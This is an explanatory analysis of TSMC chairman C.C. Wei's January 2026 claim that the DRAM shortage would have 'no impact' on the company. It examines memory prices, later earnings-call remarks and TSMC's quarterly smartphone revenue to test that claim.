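# TSMC, the memory-chip shortage and its smartphone business: the January 2026 outlook and what followed

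## How a memory shortage can reach a company that makes processors

On 15 January 2026, C.C. Wei, chairman and chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors that the worldwide shortage of memory chips would have "no impact" on the company. He said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that most of TSMC's customers now focus on expensive phones and PCs, for which demand depends less on component prices.

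TSMC makes processors and sells no memory, so a memory shortage would affect it through its customers. Every phone, PC and server needs both a processor and memory. A manufacturer that cannot get or afford enough memory has less use for processors.

### What TSMC makes, and for whom

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Apple designs the main chip of the iPhone, and Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) on which many AI developers train and run their models. Neither has chip factories, and both are key customers of TSMC. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone processors, orders its advanced models from TSMC and sells them to phone brands. In January, Longport, an investment platform, noted that a significant portion of TSMC's business still came from iPhones and phones with Qualcomm's advanced processors. When shoppers keep their old phones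 for another year, the drop in demand therefore affects at least one other company before it affects TSMC, which sees it only after a delay.

Foundries measure their capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 are its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer nodes. A lower number means a newer process, which fits more circuitry into the same area but needs more expensive factories. In 2025, N5 brought in 36% of TSMC's wafer revenue and N3 brought in 24%, while N2 entered volume production only in the last quarter. Phone processors and AI chips compete for factory space because designers of both want the advanced nodes.

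TSMC reports its revenue by platform, meaning the kind of product a chip goes into. The smartphone platform supplied 29% of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or about $35 billion. The high-performance computing (HPC) platform, which covers chips for data centers and computers, supplied 58%. AI accelerators, the data-center chips built to train or run AI models, brought in a high-teens percentage of total revenue, only about a third of the HPC share. The HPC platform also includes processors for PCs, ordinary servers and network equipment. PC makers need memory as much as phone makers do, so part of TSMC's exposure to the shortage is in the same platform as its AI business, where growth in AI orders can hide it.

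These proportions limit how much a fall in phone orders alone could hurt TSMC. A drop of one tenth in the smartphone platform's 2025 revenue would have cost the company about $3.5 billion, or 3% of its total. TSMC forecast growth of close to 30% for 2026, so it could lose many phone orders and still report record annual revenue. "No impact" might therefore mean either that no such loss occurs or that the loss is too small to show in the total.

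### Why memory ran short

The memory at issue is DRAM, the working memory in which a phone, computer or server holds whatever it is using. Three companies dominate its production. Samsung had 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

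AI data centers use two kinds of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers, sits beside each accelerator and feeds it data quickly. The servers also contain ordinary DRAM modules. The same few manufacturers make both kinds, along with the memory for phones and PCs, and their factories can produce only a limited number of wafers. When cloud companies order more and accept higher prices, the manufacturers shift production toward them, leaving less for other buyers.

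Demand for ordinary server memory contributed to the shortage along with demand for HBM. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) attributed the rise in server DRAM prices to the cloud companies' data-center expansion. TrendForce also expected DDR5, the current standard DRAM for PCs and servers, to earn its makers more in 2026 than HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. A maker that moved wafers away from HBM would thus have had good reason to sell the resulting memory to data centers rather than phone brands. AI servers now also compete for the low-power DRAM that phones use. Samsung and SK Hynix are pursuing demand for SOCAMM2, a low-power memory module for these servers, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

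Memory output has hardly risen in response to the shortage. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. On average, buyers paid roughly four and a half times as much for the same amount of memory, though a shift toward expensive types such as HBM may account for part of the increase.

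Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, since new plants take time to build and equip. SK Hynix told investors in October that the contracts it had signed or was negotiating covered practically all its DRAM and HBM output until 2029. Sellers negotiating contracts benefit when buyers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts should be treated with some caution, but the contracts themselves are stronger evidence. Burke, Williams and Thang argue in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (2026) that memory makers have committed more of their output, for longer, to fewer customers, and that consumers have lost out as a result.

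The amount left for buyers without such contracts is hard to establish. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to rise in the last quarter of 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if some buyers receive less while others receive more.

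### What memory costs

Large buyers negotiate DRAM contract prices with the makers by the month or the quarter instead of paying the daily market price. TrendForce tracks these contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. In the table below, the price change for late 2025 comes from Evertiq (2026), the one for early 2026 from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), and the later ones from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

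| Quarter | Change in price on the quarter before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45% to +50% | Reported |
| January–March 2026 | +90% to +95% | Forecast, 2 February 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | +10% to +15% | Forecast, 18 November 2026 |
| January–March 2027 | +5% to +10% | Forecast, 18 November 2026 |
| April–June 2027 | +3% to +8% | Forecast, 18 November 2026 |
| July–September 2027 | 0% to +5% | Forecast, 18 November 2026 |
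| October–December 2027 | 0% to +5% | Forecast, 18 November 2026 |

Wei's statement came at the start of the steepest rise in the table. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip for PCs and servers sold for about $52 under contract in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). That was 4% more than in September and over twice the price at the end of 2025. The price had set a record every month since January. Phones use a different type of DRAM, so the $52 figure is a better guide to the direction of their memory costs than to the amount.

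Some buyers, including Chinese companies, have started to put off purchases because DRAM prices are so high, as Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported on 2 December. Price caps in long-term contracts now cover about half of all purchases, which also slows the price increase.

TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, compounded, would raise conventional DRAM prices by 8% to 31% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Counterpoint expects smaller increases early in the year and stable prices from about midyear. A more bearish forecast in *D램 호황에 '정점' 경고…"이르면 내년 말 가격 하락* (서, 2026) is that prices will fall from the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest, as makers add capacity and data-center investment becomes less certain. Even then, phone makers would face most of another year at or near record prices. Such forecasts have been badly wrong before. In late October 2025,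 with a third of the quarter gone, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 18% to 23% that quarter, but they rose about twice as much.

### From memory prices to TSMC's orders

The simplest way the shortage can hurt TSMC is by making phones more expensive, which reduces sales. When memory prices rise, a phone maker must accept a thinner margin or charge more, and if it charges more, some customers keep the phone they have. The industry then needs fewer phone processors, including those made by TSMC. In January, the bank Macquarie forecast that smartphone sales would fall 11.6% for the year, and by September the research firm IDC expected a fall of 16.7%.

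Wei's argument about expensive phones applies specifically to this danger, and simple arithmetic supports it. A hypothetical $50 increase in memory costs would add 25% to the price of a $200 phone but 5% to the price of a $1,000 phone. Expensive phones are only partly protected, because they usually contain more memory and so their costs rise by more in dollars.

Phone makers can also hold their prices down by saving on other parts, and the processor is one of the most expensive. A brand might keep last year's chip for another season or choose one from an older node. It would then sell as many phones as before, but TSMC would earn less on each, and shipment figures would not show the loss. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects device makers to fit less flash storage, the memory that holds photos and apps when the power is off. That would not reduce TSMC's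 revenue if the processor stayed the same.

Finished processors could also pile up. A brand that has processors but no memory cannot complete its phones, even if demand is strong. It will use up the processors it has before ordering more, so TSMC will notice only when the next orders are smaller. At the end of 2025, the largest phone and PC brands still had steady stocks of DRAM, while companies that assemble memory modules and makers of enterprise servers faced severe shortages, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). Wei told investors in January that customers had not changed their behavior, but large brands that still had memory had little reason to change it yet.

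The shortage could also hold back AI servers, which drive the fastest-growing part of TSMC's business. A server cannot ship without memory modules, and an accelerator cannot work without HBM, which sits in the same package as the processor. If either kind of memory runs short, cloud companies may postpone orders for the chips TSMC makes.

High memory prices may limit what cloud companies spend on processors before a lack of memory chips does. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, forecast that memory would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending (their outlay on data centers and equipment) in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that total capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, that leaves about 105 for everything except memory in 2026 and 95 in 2027. The budget for processors, buildings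 and power equipment would thus shrink by about 9% in 2027, even as total spending grew by half. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the reduction may be smaller. But if the August figures are even roughly right, expensive memory now threatens TSMC's data-center business as well as its smartphone business.

The shortage, however, has the same cause as TSMC's best business. Cloud companies are buying up DRAM to fill servers, which also need accelerators, general processors and network chips, many of them made by TSMC. In January Wei described the company's capacity as very tight and said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck in their expansion. If a phone order is canceled under those conditions, TSMC can offer the wafers to a customer who has been waiting for them rather than leave a factory idle. The company said it already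 shifts capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes to suit demand.

TSMC cannot always reassign capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Engineers design a chip for one particular node, so capacity that a phone customer gives up helps an AI customer only if it suits that customer's chip or if TSMC can convert the equipment. The AI customer must also be able to get the HBM its chip needs. Whether lost phone orders cost TSMC money therefore depends on how long the queue for its wafers is and whether the companies in that queue can get memory.

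## What TSMC's managers said about memory and phones

Wei grew more confident about phones as the January call went on. According to TSMC's transcript, he opened with a warning about component prices, then told one analyst that the phone market would barely grow and another that TSMC would feel no impact. The warning and the reassurance are part of the same argument, which does not fully support its conclusion.

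### The January exchanges

In his prepared remarks, Wei said TSMC saw risks for 2026 from tariffs and rising component prices, "especially in consumer related and price sensitive end market segments", so it would be "prudent" in its planning. Analysts, not Wei, identified memory as the component that mattered. Wei also said that all four of TSMC's main platforms, including smartphones, would contribute to growth over the next several years.

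Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked what PC and smartphone shipments TSMC was assuming, given the cost of memory. Wei gave no number but expected higher memory prices to leave "very minimal" growth in units. Macquarie was more pessimistic, predicting that same month that smartphone sales would fall by more than a tenth.

Wei then told Chan that TSMC itself "did not feel our customers changed their behavior". He said demand was "still strong" because TSMC supplies chips for most high-end smartphones, and demand for those phones depends less on the price of memory. He added that TSMC was working to close the gap between demand and supply, and that it had to supply many wafers "to them also", apparently meaning the phone and PC customers. Chan said this fitted the company's long-term growth forecast.

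Arthur Lai, an analyst at Macquarie, raised the memory shortage again later in the call. He said investors worried about softer demand this year and particularly next year, and asked how TSMC's customers, and those customers' own customers, would deal with the shortage. Jeff Su, TSMC's director of investor relations, took the question to be about 2027, since Wei had already covered 2026. "For TSMC, no impact," Wei replied. He pointed again to high-end devices and said his customers continued to give TSMC "a very healthy forecast, this year and next year".

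So Wei's best-known sentence on the memory shortage was mainly a forecast for 2027. Events up to December 2026 can be evidence against it but cannot prove it right or wrong.

Wei also did not answer the part of Lai's question about how phone makers would cope with tight supply. He talked only about how shoppers respond to prices and did not address brands that cannot get enough memory to finish their phones.

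### The argument behind "no impact"

Wei's answers to Chan and Lai together make an argument with four premises:

- Higher memory prices will hold growth in phone and PC sales close to zero.
- TSMC's customers mostly sell expensive phones and PCs.
- Demand for expensive devices depends less on component prices than demand for cheap ones.
- TSMC's customers have not changed their behavior, and they forecast healthy demand for 2026 and 2027.

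From these Wei concluded that the shortage would have no impact on TSMC.

He stated the premise about expensive phones in two different ways. He told Chan that TSMC supplies most of the high-end smartphones, which describes its share of the expensive end of the market. TSMC could have that share and still do a large business in processors for cheaper phones. He told Lai that most of his customers focus on the high end, but a few large customers with cheaper products could still account for a good deal of revenue. Neither statement gives the most important figure here, the share of TSMC's phone revenue that comes from expensive phones.

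Even if TSMC's phone business is mostly high-end, its losses could depend heavily on that number. Suppose orders for expensive phones hold steady and orders for cheaper ones fall by 30%. If expensive phones bring in 80% of TSMC's phone revenue, the company loses 6% of that revenue, or about $2.1 billion at the 2025 level. If they bring in 60%, it loses 12%, or about $4.2 billion.

People who are less sensitive to prices than others still buy somewhat fewer phones when prices rise. The premise about price therefore supports a smaller impact on TSMC than on the phone market as a whole, but not zero impact.

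That leaves the customers' forecasts as the main evidence. They would be enough on their own if they showed that the big phone customers will order what they had planned to, whatever the reason. But a forecast can be healthy and still be lower than it would have been without the shortage. If the shortage led a customer to cut its planned growth from 10% to 5%, Wei could still truthfully call its forecast healthy.

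### Three readings of "no impact"

Wei might have meant that phone customers would not cut their orders, that TSMC would sell the wafers to someone else if they did, or only that the company's total revenue would stay on target. How much later evidence weakens his claim depends on which of these he meant.

His words in January mostly support the claim that orders would hold up. He spoke of unchanged behavior, strong demand and healthy forecasts, which all concern what customers were asking for rather than TSMC's ability to manage without them. The remark about wafers also supports the claim, because it includes phone and PC makers among the customers that TSMC was struggling to supply. Both analysts had asked about demand, so they would naturally have taken his answer to be about demand.

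Wei did not tell either of them that AI customers would replace phone customers. That interpretation is based on his other comments about capacity. Later in the January call, he told Brett Simpson of Arete Research that a new factory takes two to three years to build. The $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 would therefore add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027, so other customers would probably still be waiting for wafers in 2027.

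In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei said that customers use the 3-nanometer node for phones as well as AI chips, and that TSMC was adding three 3-nanometer factories because of AI. On that node, at least, TSMC could shift a phone maker's capacity to an AI customer without converting equipment. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether demand for the most advanced nodes exceeded supply by even more than 30% to 50%. Wei would not give a figure, but he called the gap "very big".

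In April, Wei said that although capacity was tight, TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". If that is right, TSMC does not take wafers from a phone maker that still wants them and give them to an AI company. It could still resell wafers that the phone maker has canceled, so the remark does not contradict this reading.

The words "For TSMC" give some support to the reading that total revenue would stay on target, since they suggest the company as a whole. Wei also gave his 2026 revenue forecast in the same remarks as his warning about component prices, so he had presumably allowed for them. TSMC had published no revenue forecast for 2027. The closest was its expectation that revenue growth would approach an average of 25% a year over the five years from 2024. Revenue grew by 35.9% in 2025. If it grew by 30% in 2026, TSMC could reach that average by growing about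 20% a year from 2027 on, so it could have a bad year for phones and still meet the target.

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from close to 30% in January to about 44% in October. The difference is about $17 billion, roughly half of the smartphone platform's revenue in all of 2025. TSMC could have lost that much more phone revenue and still met its January forecast. On this reading, "no impact" would be nearly certain to come true, and investors would learn almost nothing about phones from it.

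Wei was answering live, in a few sentences, and may not have settled on any one of these three meanings. But the interpretation that phone orders would hold up fits what he said best, and it is also the easiest to prove wrong.

### How the wording changed by October

TSMC held three more earnings calls in 2026, and in each, Wei's prepared remarks included a sentence or two about consumer markets. The October entry in the table paraphrases a Chinese translation.

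| Call | Wei's prepared remarks on price-sensitive markets | Forecast for 2026 revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| January | "uncertainties and risk" from rising component prices | Close to 30% |
| April | "very mindful of the impact" of rising component prices | Above 30% |
| July | Consumer and price-sensitive segments "being challenged" | Slightly above 40% |
| October | The same segments still affected by rising component prices | About 44% |

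By July, Wei said he was seeing harm that had been a possibility in January. He still raised his revenue forecast at every step because AI demand was growing faster than he had expected. He never isolated the effect of component prices, mentioning them alongside tariffs in January, the situation in the Middle East in April, and general economic uncertainty after that.

Wei's most direct admission came in April, when Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether weak consumer demand had started to affect TSMC's own demand from smartphones and PCs. Su rephrased the question as one about the effect of memory prices on "the end market", and Wei answered that version. He said the rise in memory prices "definitely has some impact" on price-sensitive markets, especially PCs and smartphones, and that TSMC had seen a "little bit softer market". High-end smartphones "continue to do better", which was to TSMC's advantage.

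Wei's January statement of "no impact" was about TSMC itself. In April he acknowledged an impact on the phone and PC markets, where he had already expected hardly any growth. He was not retracting the earlier statement, but reporting a slowdown he had expected and had now seen.

His omissions in April are more telling. He did not repeat that phone customers had kept to their usual behavior or that their forecasts were healthy. When he spoke of customers' positive outlook, he was talking about AI. "Continue to do better" is vaguer than "still strong". It could mean that sales of expensive phones were rising, or only that they were holding up better than sales of cheap ones. Lin had asked about TSMC's own orders, got an answer about the market, and did not follow up.

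In July, analysts asked about capital spending, competitors, packaging and new factories, but not about demand for phones. Felix Pan of KGI Securities came closest when he described consumer demand as weak in a question about older process nodes. Wei agreed that consumer products were "not in a high demand". He was discussing nodes well behind those used for high-end phone processors, so his answer is only indirect evidence about TSMC's main phone business.

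In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei whether TSMC should be earning more now that memory companies were so profitable. Half-joking, Wei said he was jealous of their 86% gross margin, but that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive that. He was explaining TSMC's own pricing, but by the third quarter DRAM buyers, some of them TSMC customers, were paying about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. Memory is only one part of a phone, so an increase on that scale need not ruin a phone maker. But if customers could not bear such an increase from TSMC, it is hard to believe that a similar one from their memory suppliers would not affect their orders.

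By then analysts had begun to ask about memory as a problem for AI. In July, Chan pointed out that memory was taking up a large part of AI spending and asked what this meant for TSMC's growth. Su left memory out when he restated the question, and Wei said only that AI growth was stronger than the company had forecast. Laura Chen of Citigroup, who asked the first question in October, listed HBM among the things that might hold back AI data centers.

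In January Wei told Lai that memory would have no impact on TSMC in 2027, but on the October call he gave component prices as a reason for caution about that year. In the Chinese translation given by 张, in *台积电法说会*, he says that component prices and economic uncertainty were still weighing on consumer and price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was therefore being prudent in its plans for 2027. An English summary, AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, describes these markets as "being challenged", the phrase Wei used in July, so his view of them had probably not changed much, but he was now applying it to 2027.

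Both statements can be true. In January, Wei had already expressed caution while also saying "no impact", and careful planning does not have to mean lower orders. In the same October remarks, he said annual capacity for TSMC's 2-nanometer family would more than double in 2027, supported by strong demand from smartphones as well as from AI and other high-performance computing.

He had also mentioned strong smartphone demand for 2-nanometer chips in January and April. Of everything TSMC's managers said after January, this best supports the view that phone orders were holding up, but it covers only one node. When the maker of an expensive phone moves to a new node, it orders more chips there and fewer on the old node, so its total orders may not change. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January that the company also charges more for each new node. TSMC could therefore earn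 more from phones while making processors for fewer of them.

### How much weight the managers' words can bear

TSMC's managers know things about the phone industry that outside forecasters do not. Customers start working with the company at least two to three years before they need a chip, which Wei said in July gives TSMC "a very good idea" of their product roadmaps and production plans. If a large phone customer had decided by mid-January to cut its orders sharply, Wei would very likely have known. His statement that customers had not changed their behavior is therefore good evidence about their plans at that time, but much weaker evidence about 2027, because the largest brands still had memory in stock.

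When supply is short, a phone maker has a reason to keep its forecast high for as long as it can, because if it lowers the forecast and its sales then recover, it may not get the capacity back. Wei knows that forecasts run high. He said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are aggressive and TSMC has to apply its own judgment. He was explaining how the company decides on new capacity, with AI very much in mind, but the same caution should apply to the phone makers' forecasts he had relied on in January. For AI, he also questioned the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips, but he mentioned no similar check on phone demand.

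He also had reasons to reassure investors. TSMC had just announced a capital budget well above the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025, and investors who feared a slump in consumer demand might have asked whether the company was building too much. Still, managers who mislead investors lose credibility, and TSMC's forecasts for 2026 proved too low. That record is a reason to trust the managers about total revenue, but less of a reason to trust them about phones, because AI demand could push the total above the forecast whatever happened to phone orders.

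Wei promised prudence in nearly the same words in all four calls, while raising his revenue forecast, so the promises deserve little weight either way. The softer market he reported in April and his caution about 2027 in October are more useful, because they were changes from what he had said before.

The biggest gap in the managers' account is the lack of figures. In the January, April and July calls, they did not say what price makes a phone high-end, how much of TSMC's phone revenue comes from such phones, or how phone customers' orders compared with their earlier plans. An investor who accepted all of Wei's premises still could not have worked out how much a slump in cheap phones should cost TSMC.

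## What TSMC's reported revenue shows

TSMC's managers gave no figures for phone customers' orders, but the company reports each quarter how much of its revenue comes from smartphones. In US dollars, smartphone revenue grew strongly in the first half of 2026, then slipped to about 2% below its year-earlier level in the third quarter. Over the same year, smartphones fell from 30% of TSMC's revenue to 21%, mostly because revenue from HPC chips grew and only slightly because phone revenue fell.

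### How a share can fall while sales rise

A platform's share of revenue falls whenever its sales grow more slowly than the company's total:

new share = old share × phone growth factor ÷ total growth factor

A growth factor is one plus the growth rate, so growth of 11% gives a factor of 1.11.

In 2025 TSMC's smartphone revenue grew 11% and its HPC revenue grew 48%. According to TSMC (2026), the smartphone share of revenue fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while the HPC share rose from 51% to 58%.

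TSMC's total revenue grew 31.6% in New Taiwan dollars (NT$) and 35.9% in US dollars. The rates differ because the NT dollar rose about 3% on average against the US dollar. Huang, the chief financial officer, gave the 11% and 48% figures on the January call without naming a currency. The currency can be identified with the formula, which gives the correct share only if both growth factors are in the same currency.

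For phones, 35% × 1.11 ÷ 1.316 gives a share of 29.5% if the 11% growth is in NT$. If it is in US dollars, dividing by 1.359 instead gives 28.6%. Both results are compatible with the reported 29% because TSMC rounds its shares and growth rates to whole percentages. HPC grew much faster, and its results differ clearly between the two currencies. The ranges below allow for rounding in both the 2024 share and the growth rate.

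| Platform | 2025 share if growth is in NT$ | 2025 share if growth is in US$ | Reported 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 29.0% to 30.1% | 28.0% to 29.1% | 29% |
| HPC | 56.6% to 58.1% | 54.8% to 56.3% | 58% |

The growth rates are in NT$. The reported 58% must be at least 57.5% before rounding, and growth calculated in US dollars cannot be that high. In US dollars, smartphone revenue grew by about 15% in 2025 and HPC revenue by about 53%.

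Substantially all of TSMC's sales are in US dollars, according to its 2025 accounts, so growth measured in NT$ reflects both what customers paid and changes in the exchange rate. In 2025 the exchange rate made phone growth look smaller than it was, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was making phone growth look larger.

### Smartphone revenue quarter by quarter

TSMC reported smartphone revenue of NT$283.3 billion in its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, compared with NT$250.0 billion a year earlier. For the first six months, it reported NT$577.4 billion, compared with NT$483.6 billion. Subtracting the second quarter from the six-month totals gives NT$294.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and NT$233.6 billion for the first quarter of 2025.

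For the other quarters, TSMC's managers gave a rounded share of revenue and a rounded growth rate from the previous quarter, which are enough for a close estimate. Smartphones accounted for 21% of the $46.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

The table converts the NT$ amounts to US dollars at each quarter's average exchange rate, which is TSMC's total revenue in NT$ divided by its total in US dollars.

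| Quarter | Total revenue | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue | Change on a year earlier, in US$ | Change on a year earlier, in NT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $25.5 billion | 28% | $7.1 billion | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | $30.1 billion | 27% | $8.0 billion | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 30% | $9.9 billion | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 32% | $10.7 billion | +13% | +9% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 26% | $9.3 billion | +31% | +26% |
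| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 22% | $9.0 billion | +11% | +13% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 21% | $9.7 billion | −2% | +5% |

Multiplying the rounded share by total revenue gives slightly different amounts. For the second quarter of 2026, it gives $8.8 billion, while the exact share of 22.3% gives $9.0 billion.

The smartphone growth figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the least certain. TSMC (2026) reported that total revenue was 25.5% higher in US dollars than a year earlier, which puts the total for the fourth quarter of 2024 at about $26.9 billion. Smartphones made up 35% of that total, or about $9.4 billion, but because the 35% is rounded, smartphone revenue could have grown by 11% to 16%.

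TSMC's phone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 5% higher than a year earlier in NT$, but lower in US dollars. The average value of one US dollar rose from NT$29.9 to NT$32.0 between the two quarters, so a phone customer that paid TSMC the same number of US dollars in both would have generated 7% more revenue in NT$.

Phone customers paid TSMC about $28 billion over the first nine months of 2026, 12% more than in the same months of 2025, so a severe slump in phone orders seems unlikely. But all of the growth came in the first half. That period is a weaker test of Wei's claim than the third quarter, because the largest phone brands still had memory in stock when the year began and any effect of the shortage had had less time to reach TSMC's orders.

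### Why the comparison has to be with a year earlier

Phone makers release many of their most expensive models in the autumn and order the processors in the months before. TSMC's smartphone revenue therefore tends to rise in the second half of the year and fall in the first. Smartphone revenue rose 19% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results* attributes the rise mainly to chips for the iPhone 17. Smartphone revenue rose another 11% in the fourth quarter, then fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4% in the second.

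TSMC's phone revenue was 11% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It was about 16% lower in US dollars than at the end of 2025, and memory prices were soaring at the time, but the year-on-year rise is a reason not to assume that the shortage caused the fall.

A quarterly increase can similarly be mistaken for a recovery. On the October call, Huang reported that smartphone revenue had grown 10% from the second quarter to the third, but the increase a year earlier had been almost twice as large. The gap is wider in US dollars, with growth of 9% in the third quarter of 2026 and 24% in the third quarter of 2025.

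Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the seasonal pattern only if phone makers keep to the same calendar. If a large customer takes delivery of its new processors a few weeks earlier or later than the year before, hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can move between quarters. A shift like that could explain a 2% decline in one quarter.

### How much rounding blurs the third quarter

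It is unclear from the reported shares alone whether phone revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, because they are rounded to whole percentages. The 21% share could be between 20.5% and 21.5%, and the 30% share a year earlier between 29.5% and 30.5%, so the change in phone revenue in US dollars could be anywhere from −5% to +3%.

The growth rates narrow this down because they apply to exact second-quarter amounts. In 2025, phone revenue grew 19%, from NT$250.0 billion in the second quarter to between NT$296.2 billion and NT$298.7 billion in the third, allowing for rounding in the growth rate. In 2026, it grew 10%, from NT$283.3 billion to between NT$310.2 billion and NT$313.0 billion. Converted to US dollars at each quarter's average exchange rate, third-quarter phone revenue fell 1% to 3% from 2025 to 2026.

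This assumes that the quarterly growth rates are in NT$, like the annual ones, and the figures for the third quarter of 2025 confirm it. TSMC's total revenue grew 6.0% in NT$ that quarter, while TSMC (2025) reported growth of 10.1% in US dollars. Phones had supplied 26.8% of revenue in the second quarter, and phone revenue then grew 19%. The formula gives a new share of 30% if that 19% is in NT$ and 29% if it is in US dollars, and TSMC reported 30%.

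The calculation also assumes that phone revenue was spread over the quarter in the same way as other revenue. If more of it came in a month when the exchange rate was unusually high or low, the result could be off by a fraction of a percentage point, or perhaps slightly more. A small decline is therefore the best estimate, but not certain. It seems clear that phone revenue had stopped growing in US dollars, after growing by about 15% in 2025 and 21% in the first half of 2026.

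Even so, this small decline explains almost none of the fall in the smartphone share. If phone revenue had stayed flat in US dollars, its share would still have dropped from 30% to about 21%, because total revenue grew 41%. HPC revenue grew nearly 70% and accounted for roughly 95% of the total increase. The smartphone share had also fallen in the second quarter, from 27% to 22%, even though phone revenue grew 11%.

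### What the full-year forecast implies for phones

By October TSMC had raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth in US dollars from close to 30% to about 44%, but it left its capital budget unchanged that month (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC's 2025 revenue was $122.4 billion, so 30% growth would have meant about $159 billion in 2026, and 44% growth would mean about $176 billion.

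TSMC's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $122.8 billion, already slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects another $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter, which would put growth for the year between 43% and 45%, according to *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026). If Wei meant only that TSMC's total revenue would stay on target, he was right about 2026 by a wide margin.

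TSMC forecasts its total revenue for the fourth quarter but not its smartphone revenue. Smartphones would need to make up about 20% of the forecast total to match the $10.7 billion of a year earlier. To reach that, smartphone revenue would have to grow about 10% from the third quarter in US dollars, compared with 7% the year before. If it grows 7% again, it will be about 2% lower than a year earlier, the same decline as in the third quarter.

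A reported share of 20% would not show whether smartphone revenue rose or fell, since rounding allows for anything from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. The growth rate Huang gives for the quarter will narrow the range if it is adjusted for the exchange rate.

Phone revenue will almost certainly be higher in 2026 than in 2025. It would be lower only if fourth-quarter phone revenue were less than about $7.8 billion, a fifth below the third quarter, and it normally rises in the fourth quarter. Another 7% seasonal rise would bring growth for the year to about 8% and make annual phone revenue the highest in this series. The formula then gives a smartphone share of about 22%, down from 29%.

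### What revenue cannot show

Phone revenue depends on how many wafers customers buy, which nodes they choose and what TSMC charges for each. The mix of nodes changed quickly during 2026. The 2-nanometer node, N2, brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter, or NT$31.9 billion, and 8% in the third. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N2 brought in roughly $3 billion in the third.

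TSMC has good reason to charge more for N2 wafers than for wafers from older nodes. On the January call, Huang said that N2 capacity costs substantially more per unit to build than N3 capacity. The company does not publish how much of its N2 revenue comes from phones. If all of it came from phones, N2 would account for about a third of smartphone revenue in the third quarter.

Revenue can stay nearly flat while volume falls sharply if customers shift to more expensive wafers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that over a year phone customers moved a fifth of their wafers to a node that costs 50% more per wafer. The average price of their wafers would rise by 10%, so a 2% fall in revenue would mean an 11% fall in wafers. Flat revenue is therefore weak evidence that TSMC is making as many phone chips as before.

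Fewer wafers also need not mean fewer phones. A processor of similar complexity is smaller on a newer, denser node, so TSMC can fit more processors on each wafer. Designers usually use some of the saved space for extra features, which makes it difficult to work back from revenue to wafers and then to phones. Counts of phones are better evidence of how many were sold.

Revenue from the smartphone platform also combines processors for expensive and cheap phones, so growth at the expensive end could hide a fall at the cheap end.

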